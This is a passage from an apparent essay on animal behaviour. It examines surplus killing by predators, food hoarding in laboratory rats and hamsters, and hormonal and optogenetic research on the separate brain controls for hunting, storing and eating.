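Maupin and Riechert then crossed spiders from the two kinds of habitat. In this species, sons inherit aggressiveness only from their mothers, while daughters inherit it from both parents. If superfluous killing came from inherited aggressiveness, it should follow the same pattern, and it did. All the hybrid daughters killed superfluously at high rates, and so did sons whose mothers came from poor habitats. Sons whose mothers came from rich habitats almost never did.

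This is strong evidence that the waste comes with a more general readiness to attack. It is reasonable to infer from where the aggressive spiders live that scarcity favoured their aggressiveness, but the crosses don't test this. The spiders may also have left some prey partly eaten because they feed selectively, as the bears do, but this cannot explain prey they never tasted.

Both explanations predict more uneaten kills when prey is dense, because a choosy predator can be choosier and an overeager one has more chances to attack. *Effects of prey density, temperature and predator diversity on nonconsumptive predator-driven mortality* (Veselý, Boukal and colleagues, 2017) reports such an increase when dragonfly larvae and crayfish hunted young carp, but this does little to show which explanation is right. The share of carp that died uneaten averaged 4% per predator and reached 20%, while fewer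 than 1% died in tanks without predators. Some of the dead fish had no visible wounds, and Veselý and colleagues suspect that these died of stress in the predator's presence, perhaps made worse by low oxygen in crowded water. If so, counting every uneaten carp as a surplus kill would overestimate the killing.

Some small predators eat all the prey they kill, at least under the conditions researchers have tried. Zhang, Schausberger and Zhang (2026), in *Maternal age and density shape offspring foraging strategies in a predatory mite*, gave each of 140 newly hatched mites ten prey larvae and checked them every half hour for six hours. They expected the offspring of younger mothers to waste more prey, but every mite that killed a larva ate it completely. They did not test older mites or larger numbers of prey, so the species may still kill more than it eats in other circumstances.

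### When killing everything pays

A rough calculation shows how much waste a useful habit can tolerate. All the figures are invented. Suppose a meal is worth 100 units to a predator on an ordinary day. In a lean week the same meal may prevent starvation, so let it be worth 300. One more kill, made while the predator is full and the prey is easy to catch, costs 5 units of energy. Suppose also that there is one chance in four of a lean week while the carcass is still edible, and that if the lean week comes, the predator has two chances in five of finding the carcass before rot or thieves do. The chance that it eats the carcass when it needs it is then 10%, and the average gain from the extra kill is

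(0.10 × 300) − 5 = 25 units

The predator breaks even if it later eats one carcass in 60, because 5 is a sixtieth of 300. So the habit does it no net harm even if the other 59 rot.

Old meat can become valuable when fresh kills are scarce. According to *Foraging and Feeding Ecology of the Gray Wolf* (Stahler, 2006), wolf packs in Yellowstone typically kill an elk every two or three days. But wolves there have also gone several weeks without fresh meat, living on old carcasses that were mostly bone and hide.

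Now suppose that a predator that has eaten its fill meets 20 easy prey animals a year, ten in warm weather and ten in cold. Warm carcasses rot before it can use them, and it eats 20% of the cold ones in a lean week. Three possible rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Extra kills | Cost | Value of meals eaten later | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill whenever possible | 20 | 100 | 600 | 500 |
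| Kill extra only in cold weather | 10 | 50 | 600 | 550 |

Killing whenever possible easily beats stopping when full, and it does almost as well as the more discriminating rule. Natural selection might therefore do little to refine it, unless each hunt is dangerous or takes a lot of energy. A weasel risks a dangerous chill every time it leaves the nest, so it probably benefits more from the discriminating rule.

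A predator does better to stop when full if extra kills are risky or the meat seldom keeps. If the prey fights back and the predator loses 40 units per kill, it loses more than the average gain of 30. Each extra carcass is also less likely to be useful than the one before, because a predator can eat only so much in one lean week. At some point another kill is no longer worth making, though that point may come long after the predator is full.

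The same numbers can support the by-product explanation, through Tinbergen's argument about the missing brake. If the predator never ate any of its extra kills, 20 of them would waste 100 units a year, but a brake that made it miss a single meal in a lean week would lose it 300. Because the wasted effort is the much smaller loss, the disposition to make extra kills can persist even if the predator never stores food.

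Hens in a henhouse cannot escape, so each additional kill may take a fox only 1 unit of energy. Wildlife Online's *Does surplus killing represent a waste of energy for foxes?* argues that killing 20 hens in one night wastes energy only if it uses more than killing one hen a night for 20 nights, breaking in each time. If a break-in takes 30 units, killing all 20 in one night takes 50 units and killing them over 20 nights takes 620, not counting any trips to fetch the dead birds.

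But this comparison assumes that the fox eats all 20 hens. If the farmer removes the carcasses in the morning and the fox keeps only the one it carried away, it has used 50 units on a meal that would have taken 31. Killing the other 19 hens has lost it only 19 units, less than a fifth of an ordinary meal, and an occasional loss of that size would hardly count against a habit that benefits the fox in other situations. The risk of being shot by the farmer is more serious. If staying to kill the other hens adds even a 1% chance of death, and we value the fox's life at 10,000 units, the average loss rises by another 100 units.

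The killing in a henhouse may be food storage that the farmer interrupts, or it may be an attack response unrelated to storage, and the dead hens would look the same either way.

### Do predators come back?

The most direct test is to leave the carcasses alone and see whether the predator returns, especially once fresh prey is hard to get. The International Wolf Center describes a case from Denali National Park in Alaska, where six wolves killed at least 17 caribou around 7 February 1991. Five days later the wolves had eaten or cached between 30% and 95% of each carcass. By 16 April they had dug up several and fed on them again. Someone who visited only on the first day might have concluded that the wolves had abandoned most of the meat.

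Wolves can also store a large carcass whole. Nelson (2011), in *Killing and caching of an adult White-tailed deer*, reports that a lone wolf buried an intact adult deer in 76 centimetres of snow, then returned and finished eating it four to seven days after caching it. One deer is not a surplus by most definitions, but anyone who found it on the second day would have seen an uneaten kill.

A predator may return to a carcass even if it did not kill in order to store food. Wolves scavenge, so a hungry wolf will eat a carcass whatever led to the kill. A passage quoted by the International Wolf Center describes wolves as "programmed to kill whenever possible because it is rarely possible to kill". This is close to the by-product explanation, even though the wolves later use the meat. To show that storage shaped the killing, researchers would need evidence that predators kill more when the meat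 will keep or when they have young to feed. The weasels provide the first kind. The Ravenglass foxes count against storage as a general explanation, since they buried few of the gulls they killed.

An animal's failure to return to a kill is informative only if the carcass is still there. *Corkscrew Seals* describes a male grey seal that killed other seals, ate a little of each, and did not feed on them again. But researchers often collected the carcasses within a few hours, so the seal had little chance to return. At Hansen Creek, the survey teams threw each salmon far into the woods after recording it to avoid counting it twice, so the counts could not show whether a bear would have come back for a fish it had left.

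To test the two explanations in a henhouse, someone would have to leave the dead birds in place, keep people and dogs away, and film the coop for several weeks. Ideally they would do this in winter, when the meat keeps, and again in summer. Storage would be the better explanation if foxes regularly came back for the hens in winter and killed fewer in summer, when the carcasses would rot. If they killed just as many in both seasons and left them lying, the by-product explanation would fit better.

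## Why do caged rats and hamsters keep storing food?

In a laboratory, researchers can control how much an animal eats, how far it has to carry its food and what happens to its store. Psychologists have studied storing in rats this way since Wolfe published the first experiment in 1939. Many of their rats carried home far more than they ate, and some kept storing even when they always had a pile of food beside them. *Hoarding*, John Stamm's article on research at Caltech in the 1950s, defines hoarding as collecting more than an animal can be expected to need. The experiments still have to show that the rats' stores exceeded their needs, and that depends largely on what the researchers did with the pellets after each trial.

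### The standard test

The rat lives alone in a cage with a sliding door. The door opens onto a narrow alley about a metre long, with a bin of food pellets at the far end. Once a day the researchers open the door, usually for half an hour, and then count the pellets the rat has carried into its cage.

In *The Effects of Subcortical Brain Damage on Hoarding, Nest Building, and Avoidance* (1967), Bentley gave each rat unlimited food for a week, then cut its rations over the next week until it fell to 90% of its starting weight. Bentley then tested the rat for 25 minutes on each of 11 days, with 50 grams of pellets at the end of the alley and no food in the cage. After each test, Bentley weighed the pellets in the cage and those left in the alley, and fed the rat. Researchers still use much the same method. *Assessment of Repetitive and Compulsive Behaviors Induced by Pramipexole in Rats* (2022),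 a study of a drug for Parkinson's disease, gave underfed rats half an hour a day with 24 pellets.

Rats rarely start storing food at once. According to Stamm, a rat first stretches slowly out of its cage, explores the nearest part of the alley and often tries to escape, and this may go on for days or weeks. Then it suddenly begins to store. Within a few days it reaches a peak of up to 120 pellets in half an hour, then may decline slowly to an average that it keeps up for a long time. Each rat also has its own habits. One always makes a trip without carrying anything before it starts, and another circles the bin or sits on the pellets for a while.

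### Hunger and body weight

A poor diet may not make rats store more food if they can eat enough. In Wolfe's experiment, rats that got milk, lettuce and cod liver oil with their pellets stored an average of 0.9 pellets each, while rats on pellets alone stored 47.6. But Wolfe gave the second group only enough to keep their weight steady, and Bentley points out that this amounts to underfeeding young rats, which should be growing. The difference may therefore have come from underfeeding rather than the poor diet. Bindra later fed rats diets that lacked carbohydrates, protein or minerals, but let them eat as much as they liked, and found no effect on storing.

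Underfeeding, by contrast, has a large effect. Guerra (1973), in *The effect of preweaning infantile food deprivation on hoarding in adult rats*, credits Morgan, Stellar and Johnson with showing in 1943 that it increases storing, and notes that researchers often underfeed rats beforehand to make sure that they store at all. The increase seems to come from a shortage that has built up over days, not from an empty stomach. In the procedure that Stamm describes, an underfed rat gets about 15 grams of pellets before each trial, soon learns to finish them in time, and then goes out and stores. A rat that has not eaten just before the trial stores less, because it stops to eat the first pellets it brings home.

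Body weight is a good measure of that shortage. Fantino and Cabanac described storing as a proportional response to body weight in 1980, and later experiments gave the relationship a simple form. Cabanac and Swiergiel (1989), in *Rats eating and hoarding as a function of body weight and cost of foraging*, gave rats two-hour sessions with food and spaced the sessions further apart so that the rats gradually lost weight. The rats ate the same amount in each session however thin they were, but stored more as they grew thinner. The results fell on a straight line, which can be written as

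m = c × (w₀ − w)

Here m is the mass of food a rat stores in a session, w is its body weight, w₀ is the weight at which storing would fall to zero, and c is how much it stores for each gram it is below that weight. *Ever Higher* (Gosselin and Cabanac, 1996) takes w₀ to indicate the weight that the rat's body is regulating towards. Storing may actually depend on fat rather than weight. *Ponderostat* (Cabanac and Gosselin, 1996) measured rats' body fat after each session and found that the leaner animals stored more, but it tested only three rats.

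Cabanac and Swiergiel also moved the food further away. The rats then stored less, and c became smaller, so each gram of lost weight led to less carrying. The rats were evidently responding to the effort of a trip as well as to their own condition, which we would not expect if the sight of pellets simply set off a fixed routine.

Hamsters also stored more food after a fast but did not eat more, Day (1999) reports in *Diet self selection and food hoarding after food deprivation by Siberian hamsters*. The increase in storing was greatest on the first day after food returned, and it lasted longer when the animals had lost more weight.

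Cold and age also affect how much rats store. McCleary and Morgan kept rats in an unheated attic over the winter and found that they stored more as the temperature fell. Jędrzejewska and Jędrzejewski's weasels did the same until the hardest frosts kept them in. Porter, Webster and Licklider tested seven age groups, the oldest at 328 days, and found that storing rose with the logarithm of age, so each doubling of a rat's age added about the same number of pellets. Bentley suggests that older rats may have had more practice handling pellets or more experience of going short of food, or that the behaviour may mature slowly.

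Rats that go short of food when young may also store more as adults. Hunt reported this in 1941, and again with three colleagues in 1947. The response would be useful if early hunger predicted later hunger in the conditions in which rats evolved. Later results are mixed. *Evaluating an Animal Model of Compulsive Hoarding in Humans* (Andrews-McClymont, Lilienfeld and Duke, 2013) lists one experiment from 1951 that supports Hunt and another from the same year that found no effect.

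### Does a rat have to be hungry?

The weight equation implies that a rat at its normal weight should store nothing. In 1943 Stellar likewise argued that rats store food only when they have been short of it. Bindra disagreed, arguing that deprivation is neither necessary nor sufficient for storing. Bindra thought that storing food and eating it have the same motivation, so anything that makes food attractive to a rat could make it store. Porter also found in 1951 that rats will store food without being deprived.

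Bindra seems to be right that deprivation is unnecessary for storing, but wrong that storing and eating share a motivation. Cabanac and Swiergiel's rats stored more as they lost weight but didn't eat more, which would be odd if one motivation controlled both. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues cite a 1953 result by Smith and Ross that deprivation reduces storing in rats. But elsewhere in their review, they list the 1953 papers by Smith and Ross among studies of mice, so this result may not be about rats.

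Rats can store food even when they have not been deprived of it. In *Divergent behavioral strategies in Wistar and Wistar-Kyoto rats in a naturalistic task*, Ham and McDonald (2026) compared ordinary Wistar rats with Wistar-Kyoto rats, an inbred strain that researchers use as a model of depression and anxiety. They did not restrict the rats' food, because they thought that doing so might exaggerate storing and hide subtler differences. Each rat had a sheltered chamber between two open arms and ten almonds to find. Of the 21 Wistar-Kyoto females, 18 carried all ten almonds back to the chamber. They ate few of the almonds and often arranged them in neat piles. The Wistar rats ate more and moved about more.

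Ten almonds are roughly a day's food for a rat, so a pile of ten is hardly excessive. Ham and McDonald warn that storing food is not necessarily a sign of illness and may be a sensible way of handling risk. They did not check how much the two strains like almonds, so the Wistar-Kyoto rats may have left theirs uneaten because they like almonds less.

Sex may explain some of the disagreement over deprivation. According to Andrews-McClymont and colleagues, Herberg, Pye and Blundell found in 1972 that male rats stored food only when they were short of nourishment, while females also stored it when they had enough. Researchers who used mostly males would then have been more likely to agree with Stellar. Tinbergen's sum of internal and external causes is consistent with both results. Hunger adds a great deal to the total, but a bin of pellets close to a safe cage may sometimes be enough to make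 an animal store food when it isn't hungry.

### A safe place to put it

Storing also depends on where the rat has to take the food. Stamm reports that rats moved to a strange cage stored about a tenth as many pellets as before. They still showed some interest in the pellets, dropping some in the alley outside the cage in 58% of these trials, which they never did when their own cage was available. A strange alley reduced storing for several days, and a new batch of pellets cut it to a third on the first day, before the rats got used to the smell.

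In 1944, Miller and Viek tested how the home cage affects storing, but later writers give opposite accounts of the results. Bentley reports that changing the cage's familiar smell and appearance significantly reduced storing. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues report that Miller and Viek used a strange cage to frighten the rats and that this increased storing. Stamm's figures agree with Bentley's account, so it is more likely to be right.

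Fear can increase storing if rats are afraid of the place where the food is. Rats generally avoid bright, open places, and Bindra found that they stored more when the alley was an open plank. Other researchers found that they stored more when the alley was lit. Bindra concluded that a rat stores food when its home is safer than the place with the food by a suitable margin. A bright alley increases that margin, but a rat in a strange cage has no safer home to take the food to.

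Even when pellets are plentiful, a rat might also carry some to a safe place before it needs them, so that it can eat them later without exposing itself. But the trial ends after half an hour, so a researcher who counts only the pellets eaten by then will record the rest as excess.

### Do rats store things they cannot use?

Stamm reports a test in which researchers mixed food pellets with wooden blocks that looked and smelled like them. The rats refused to store the blocks, even when the bin contained nothing else. This suggests that storing is not a fixed response to small objects near the nest.

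Rats can be selective about what they store. In another experiment that Stamm describes, rats with plenty of food but no water stored cotton pellets soaked in water. When researchers alternated the shortages, the rats stored more of whatever they lacked, though they took about two and a half times as many food pellets as wet cotton ones. After Gross and Cohn kept rats short of vitamin B for five weeks or more, the rats stored a higher ratio of normal pellets to pellets without the vitamin than they had before. They lost this preference after several weeks back on a normal diet.

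Other studies found that some rats do store inedible things. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues cite *Observations on the hoarding behavior of rats* (Licklider and Licklider, 1950) and a 1972 paper by Herberg, Pye and Blundell as finding that only females do so. They also cite a claim that wild rats store inedible, often shiny objects rather than food, which would make the laboratory behaviour somewhat unusual.

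Stamm does not give the sex of the rats that refused the blocks. If they were male, the results may not conflict. The objects in the other studies may also have been useful for something other than eating, such as gnawing or building a nest. A wooden block that smells like food but turns out to be inedible might be less attractive than an object that never resembled food. The inedible hoards are weak evidence of a drive to hoard objects regardless of their use until someone offers the same objects to both sexes and watches what the animals do with them afterwards.

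Rats can still choose what to store by a cue that does not always indicate nourishment. When researchers offered them ordinary pellets and a mash sweetened with saccharin, they stored only the mash. The mash was real food, but the rats were probably attracted by its sweetness, and saccharin provides no energy.

### Differences between strains

Some rats store much more than others in exactly the same apparatus. Stamm and colleagues at Caltech compared inbred strains and found the largest contrast between black hooded rats and Irish rats:

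| | Black hooded | Irish |
|---|---|---|
| Median pellets stored per trial | 47 | 7 |
| Median trial on which storing began | 4th day | 12th day |
| Storing once food was always in the cage | Some pellets still after 16 days | Almost none by the 5th day |

Both strains went through the same procedure, so the procedure alone cannot explain the difference. Breeding experiments confirmed that much of it is inherited. According to Andrews-McClymont and colleagues, Stamm crossed high-storing rats with low-storing ones, and the offspring stored about as much as their high-storing parents. When Stamm mated these offspring with the low-storing strain, the next generation fell into two groups, one high-storing and one low-storing. A single dominant gene would produce this pattern, because about half of that generation would inherit the gene.

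Andrews-McClymont and colleagues note that Stamm never tested whether several genes were involved, and that critics wanted the crossed offspring to be mated with one another. Later studies still found moderate to high heritability, meaning that genetic differences accounted for much of the variation between animals. As with the bank voles bred for attacking crickets, this shows that selection could change the behaviour, but not that storing helped wild rats survive.

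### A store that never grew

A simpler possible explanation for the high counts is that researchers kept removing the stored food. In all the schedules that Stamm describes, they counted the pellets at regular intervals and then put them back in the bin. Bentley's rats also began each test with no food in the cage. A rat that carried home 100 pellets on Monday had none on Tuesday, so a month of heavy storing could mean either that the rat had no sense of having enough or that it never accumulated enough.

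Suppose, with invented figures, that a rat would stop storing once it had 300 pellets, and that in each trial it makes up a fifth of what is missing:

H = k × (T − S)

H is the number of pellets it carries in a trial, T is the store it would settle for (300), S is what is already in the store, and k is the fraction it makes up each time (0.2). The same rat then gives very different results depending on what happens to its pellets:

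| Trial | Pellets carried if researchers empty the store each time | Pellets carried if the rat keeps its store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 48 |
| 5 | 60 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 8 |
| 20 | 60 | 1 |
| Total after 30 trials | 1,800 | 300 |

The rat in the middle column carries six times as much food as the store that would satisfy it, but both rats follow the same rule, which has a clear stopping point. Researchers who saw only the middle column might easily conclude that the rat would never stop carrying food.

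This matters even if rats cannot judge the size of a store. Suppose they follow the weight equation and ignore the pile. A rat that stops storing when it weighs 400 grams now weighs 360 grams, and in each session it stores half a gram of food for every gram it is underweight. It stores 20 grams in the first session. If the researchers take the food away and keep the rat's weight at 360 grams, it will store another 20 grams in every later session, for a total of 200 grams in ten sessions.

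If the experimenters let the rat keep the food, and it eats an extra 8 grams a day from its store and gains 4 grams a day, it weighs 400 grams after ten days. By then it has stored 110 grams of food and eaten 80 of them. The 30 grams left over are about two of the rations that Stamm describes, so a rule that ignores the size of the store overshoots only a little. In this example, underfeeding the rat and removing its store together produce most of the excess.

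The procedure also makes it hard to know what storing is for. Miller and Postman let rats that had grown up together store from a shared bin at the same time. Some took pellets mainly from the bin, but others took more from their neighbours' cages, and the rats that lost pellets did not resist. Miller and Postman thought this supported the idea that the rats' goal was the activity of storing and not the store itself. But if the researchers were going to feed the rats anyway, losing pellets did not harm them, and they had no chance to learn that a store could matter. Researchers have to make an animal depend on its store to find out whether the store is useful.

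### Hamsters that kept their hoards

Phillips, Robinson and Davey (1989), in *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster (Mesocricetus auratus)*, gave golden (Syrian) hamsters food for only a limited period at a time. The hamsters carried much more food to their hoards but did not eat more at each meal. Those that could keep their hoards stayed at about the same weight as hamsters with unlimited food, while those whose hoards the researchers took away quickly lost weight.

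All these hamsters stored more food than they could use during the feeding period, so a standard count would have treated the excess as surplus to their current need. But the hamsters that kept this food needed it between feeding periods to maintain their normal weight, and those without it lost weight.

The hamsters carried more food as they lost weight, so taking the hoard away also made them store more. A researcher who removed hoards and counted pellets could have mistaken this response to losing food for a stronger urge to collect. In a second experiment, Phillips and colleagues emptied and refilled the hoards. This also affected how much the hamsters stored, even when their weight did not change significantly, which suggests that hamsters respond to the size of the hoard as well as to their own condition. This is also the assumption behind the 300-pellet example.

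Their natural habits make this easier to understand. According to *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior*, wild Syrian hamsters avoid predators by living alone in burrows and come out to forage for only about 90 minutes a day, at dawn and dusk. They may travel a hundred yards or more to a source of food, fill their cheek pouches and carry the load home, so they have to eat most of their food away from where they found it. A limited feeding period in a laboratory is similar to this routine, except that in the wild nobody removes the stored food.

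Hamsters can nevertheless end a winter with food left over. In the study *Torpor patterns in common hamsters with and without access to food stores*, researchers gave some common hamsters, a larger European species, 2,000 grams of pellets to store for the season. They gave others 20 grams a day and removed whatever was left. None of the hamsters with a store used all of it. But the researchers had chosen an amount they knew would last the season even if the hamsters never went into torpor, a state in which an animal lowers its body temperature to save energy. Food was left over because the researchers provided so much, so the surplus doesn't show how much the hamsters would have gathered by themselves.

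A store can also let a hamster stay awake through the winter, on food it would not strictly need if it hibernated. *Effects of food store quality on hibernation performance in common hamsters* reports that only about half of the animals with large stores hibernated, mostly late and for a short time. It cites an earlier experiment in which hamsters with stores were less likely to hibernate than those that got daily portions and could not build up a store.

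### How much of the excess is real?

The rats' highest scores are poor evidence of an unlimited drive to hoard. Underfeeding the rats and emptying their stores probably caused most of the excess in such tests, although the exact share for rats can't be calculated from the hamster experiment. Stamm found that hamsters and rats respond to the same conditions, but hamsters store more and may be better at judging how much they have stored.

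The black hooded rats are harder to explain in this way. They still stored some pellets after more than two weeks with a pile of food always in the cage, so neither hunger nor an empty cage can be the reason. They clearly stored more than they needed at the time. Whether they stored more than they would need later is less certain, because most rats reach this stage of the test after a period of underfeeding, and sixteen days of plenty may not be enough to show that the shortage has ended for good. Stamm observed that rats returned to their old level of storing as soon as the underfeeding resumed, so it would have been reasonable for a rat in that laboratory to expect another shortage.

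But the Irish rats stopped much sooner in the same conditions. Perhaps the hooded rats were slower to adjust to a steady supply, or perhaps they would always store a little, no matter how much food they had. Leaving both strains with unlimited food and an undisturbed store for several months would help to distinguish these explanations. If the hooded rats were only slower to adjust, they should eventually stop as well, but if they always store a little, they should keep adding to a pile they never use.

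Even if a caged animal's pile kept growing, its storing would count as an evolved drive that had outlived its use only if storing had once been beneficial. The benefit is easy to see for hamsters, since a wild hamster without a store would have to leave its burrow more often, but it is much less certain for rats. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues found few studies of what storing does for rats in the wild. Laboratory strains have also been bred for many generations in cages, where storing too little or too much would not have exposed a rat to hunger or theft.

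## Are getting, storing and eating driven separately?

After a fast, Day's Siberian hamsters stored more food but did not eat more, and the grasshopper mice that d'Isa and colleagues describe kept killing crickets long after they had stopped eating them. Both results are easier to explain if getting, storing and eating food have partly separate controls than if one drive controls all three. Biologists have tested this by giving animals hormones and by switching on small groups of brain cells.

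### Seeking and consuming

The American zoologist Wallace Craig divided motivated behaviour into an appetitive phase and a consummatory phase. *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* (Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider, 2013) applies this division to food. Appetitive behaviour, such as searching, hunting or carrying food home, is flexible and brings an animal into contact with its goal. Consummatory behaviour, such as chewing and swallowing, comes last and is more reflexive.

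In rats, eating can continue after the search for food stops. When surgeons disconnect the upper part of a rat's brain from the brainstem, the rat no longer looks for food. But if researchers put food in its mouth, it swallows, and it still regulates how much it takes in.

Rats and mice will also seek something they cannot consume. *Seeking motivation and reward* describes experiments in which they learned to press a lever that briefly turned on a light, although nobody had paired the light with food or any other reward. They lose interest as the light becomes familiar, so this kind of seeking has a limit that does not depend on a full stomach.

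The German ethologist Paul Leyhausen, who studied hunting in cats, went further than Craig. He held that a cat has a separate readiness to stalk, catch, kill and eat, and that each rises and falls partly independently of the others. On this view, a cat may be ready to stalk a mouse but not to eat it, and hunger is only one of the things that can start a hunt.

*Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar sequence in rodents, which detect an insect, turn towards it, chase it, attack it, and then eat it or store it. Simple cues can trigger such steps in some animals. A toad, for instance, will attack a black bar moving lengthwise like a worm. Nobody has tested systematically whether a cue from a single sense is enough to start a hunt in rodents.

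Separate triggers don't prove Leyhausen right, because one drive could power the whole sequence while a different cue released each step. To show that two steps are driven separately, researchers have to find something that increases one but barely changes the other.

### Hormones that make hamsters store

Siberian hamsters suit such experiments better than rats and mice, which usually eat more after a fast. Several of the chemical signals involved are known. Ghrelin, a stomach hormone, rises during a fast. Brain cells release neuropeptide Y (NPY) and agouti-related protein (AgRP), both of which make laboratory rats eat.

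Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues review experiments that raised hamsters' ghrelin to the level reached after a 48-hour fast. The hamsters ate slightly more at first, then stored far more food for a long time. Injecting NPY or AgRP into the brain also greatly increased storing but only slightly increased eating. Dailey and Bartness, in *Appetitive and consummatory ingestive behaviors stimulated by PVH and perifornical area NPY*, likewise found that substances that make rats eat increase foraging or storing in Siberian hamsters more than they increase eating. Leptin, a hormone from body fat, reduces the extra storing that follows a fast or a dose of ghrelin.

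Experiments with drugs that each activate only one kind of NPY receptor suggest that NPY increases eating through the Y5 receptor and storing through the Y1 receptor. The hamsters were evidently able to eat more when the Y5 receptor was active. This counts against explaining the earlier results by a single drive, with the stomach limiting how much hamsters eat and any extra motivation going into carrying. Damage to the arcuate nucleus, which many researchers regard as the brain's main centre for appetite, also weakened the effect of NPY on eating but not its effect on storing.

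Hamsters given NPY and AgRP together ate more within an hour, but the increase in storing appeared only 4 to 14 hours after the injection. By then, two more brain regions had become active. These results are good evidence that eating and storing have partly separate controls in this species.

The same hormones can work differently in other animals. Henderson, Cockcroft and colleagues report in *Peripherally injected ghrelin and leptin reduce food hoarding and mass gain* that both hormones made coal tits, small birds that store seeds, hoard less. We therefore can't infer how readily a fox will bury a hen from how a hamster responds to ghrelin.

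Surroundings can also affect whether a hungry animal eats or stores food. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation Are Associated with Activation*, studied male Brandt's voles, grassland rodents that store food in autumn for the winter. In one experiment, where the voles could not store food, those that had fasted for 48 hours ate 33% more than the others in the first two hours after food returned. In another, a 90-centimetre tube connected each vole's home cage to a cage with food, and the fasted voles carried home 140% more food than the others but did not eat more.

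Each group had only seven voles, and the two experiments used different animals. Zhang and colleagues excluded six voles from the storing experiment because they had stored little or nothing beforehand, so the result applies to voles that already tended to store. The paper reports a one-tailed P value of 0.05 for the difference in storing, which is only just significant, but the test statistic printed beside it would normally give a value well below 0.01. One of the two numbers may be a misprint.

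Eating and storing were not completely separate in the voles' brains, since both increased activity in cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation. The voles may have had a general readiness to do something about food, and other controls and the layout of the cage may have determined what they did.

### Brain cells that set off hunting

Neuroscientists use optogenetics to study single steps of a hunt. They inject a small part of a mouse's brain with a virus that carries a gene making cells of a chosen type sensitive to light. They can then make those cells fire by shining blue light through an implanted optical fibre, and stop the firing by turning the light off.

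Park, Jeong and colleagues (2018), in *Medial preoptic circuit induces hunting-like actions to target objects and prey*, used light to stimulate cells in the medial preoptic area, near the front of the hypothalamus. These cells send fibres to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps control both hunting and defence. During stimulation, mice eagerly handled objects, chased moving ones, and hunted down crickets and bit them to death. The stimulation had these effects only when the target was in the part of the visual field that both eyes share. Park and colleagues could also steer a mouse along a set route by mounting an object on its head and timing the light.

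Tan, Shi and colleagues (2022) write in *Lateral Hypothalamus Calcium/Calmodulin-Dependent Protein Kinase II α Neurons Encode Novelty-Seeking Signals* that this circuit makes mice attack prey but not eat it. In their own experiments, they used light to stimulate cells in the lateral hypothalamus, which receive signals from the medial preoptic area. Mice picked up a foam cube in their mouths, ran around with it, and dropped it when the light went off. They normally kept away from a ping-pong ball on a stick, but with the light on they chased it closely. They also tore a cotton ball to pieces without eating it.

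These mice did eat real food. Although they were well fed, they swallowed food pellets greedily, and they killed and ate all five crickets they were given. If the light went off while a mouse was dealing with a cricket, the mouse dropped and ignored it.

When Tan and colleagues stimulated only the fibres that run from these cells to the periaqueductal grey, the mice showed a narrower range of behaviour. They bit a cotton ball but did not carry it about, and they chased moving food but rarely followed the ping-pong ball. Carrying an object and biting it therefore seem to depend on partly different connections, even when the signals start in the same group of cells.

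In *GABAergic basal forebrain projections to the periaqueductal gray promote food consumption* (2021), Roman-Ortiz, Guevara and Clem used light to stimulate cells in the basal forebrain, at the front of the brain's underside. During stimulation, well-fed mice ate more food and gnawed more wood from a willow branch. When there was nothing to eat, they licked and bit their surroundings or raised their empty paws to their mouths as if eating. They also attacked battery-powered toy bugs and a remote-controlled car, which they never did with the light off. Control mice, which lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for stimulation, approached the car but did not attack it.

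During stimulation, the mice did not hunt crickets or toy bugs that the researchers had immobilized, but made eating movements instead. They also did not attack other mice. The light could apparently replace hunger, but the mice still needed to see something move before they would hunt. This roughly fits Tinbergen's idea that internal state and outside cues add together.

Stimulating the same cells did not make hungry mice press a lever they had learned to press for food more often. Stimulating only the fibres to the periaqueductal grey did increase lever pressing. How much mice eat and how hard they work for food can therefore change separately, depending on exactly where the light is delivered.

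### What stimulation can and cannot show

These experiments show that certain cells can start chasing, biting or eating in an animal that has little need for food, but not that the same cells start these behaviours in ordinary life. Roman-Ortiz and colleagues made the cells they studied fire together 20 times a second, a pattern that an undisturbed brain may never produce. A group of cells that looks uniform may also contain smaller groups with different jobs, and the light switches them all on at once.

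Tan and colleagues made mice eat by stimulating the cells with light. But in recordings from hungry mice, the cells' activity rose sharply when a mouse bit a cricket and fell when it began to eat. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cells represent appetite, which drops once the mouse has food. If so, the light may keep the mouse in a state that eating would normally end.

When Tan and colleagues used a drug to quiet these cells, fasted mice lost interest in crickets, so the cells seem to be necessary for attacks. The cells were also active during normal attacks, and stimulating them could start attacks. Together, recording, silencing and stimulating the cells gives much better evidence of their role in attacks than stimulation alone.

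Even then, it may not be clear what the cells do. Roman-Ortiz and colleagues taught mice to fear a tone by pairing it with an electric shock. The mice normally froze when they heard it, but with the light on they froze much less and made eating movements instead. They remembered the tone normally the next day, so the stimulation had not stopped them from learning that it was dangerous. Mice that attack a toy car may have a stronger urge to hunt, or they may have lost some of the caution that usually holds the urge back.

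Mice also bit bottle caps when researchers used a laser to stimulate the central amygdala, another region involved in hunting, according to Yale Scientific's *the hunt is on mapping brain patterns during predatory hunting* (2017). When a pellet lay in the far corner of the cage, some mice ate their cotton bedding instead, and others chewed through the laser cable, which ended the stimulation. The laser seems to have produced an urge to seize and bite, which the mice directed at whatever was closest. These results aren't evidence that mice have a natural drive to collect bottle caps or eat cotton.

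It is even harder to draw conclusions about human disorders from these results. In Medical Xpress' *Animal cyborg* (2018), Daesoo Kim, one of the researchers on the medial preoptic experiment, says that it provides evidence for treating compulsive hoarding and kleptomania, but the experiment tested neither. People with hoarding disorder have great difficulty discarding their possessions, whereas Tan and colleagues' mice let go of the foam cube as soon as the light went off. Studies of people with brain damage are more relevant to human collecting.

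### Wanting and liking

The American neuroscientist Kent Berridge divided reward differently, into "wanting" and "liking". "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on an animal. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction when the animal gets the reward. Researchers usually put both terms in quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious. They measure "wanting" by how readily an animal approaches or works for something, and "liking" partly by its facial expressions, since rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one.

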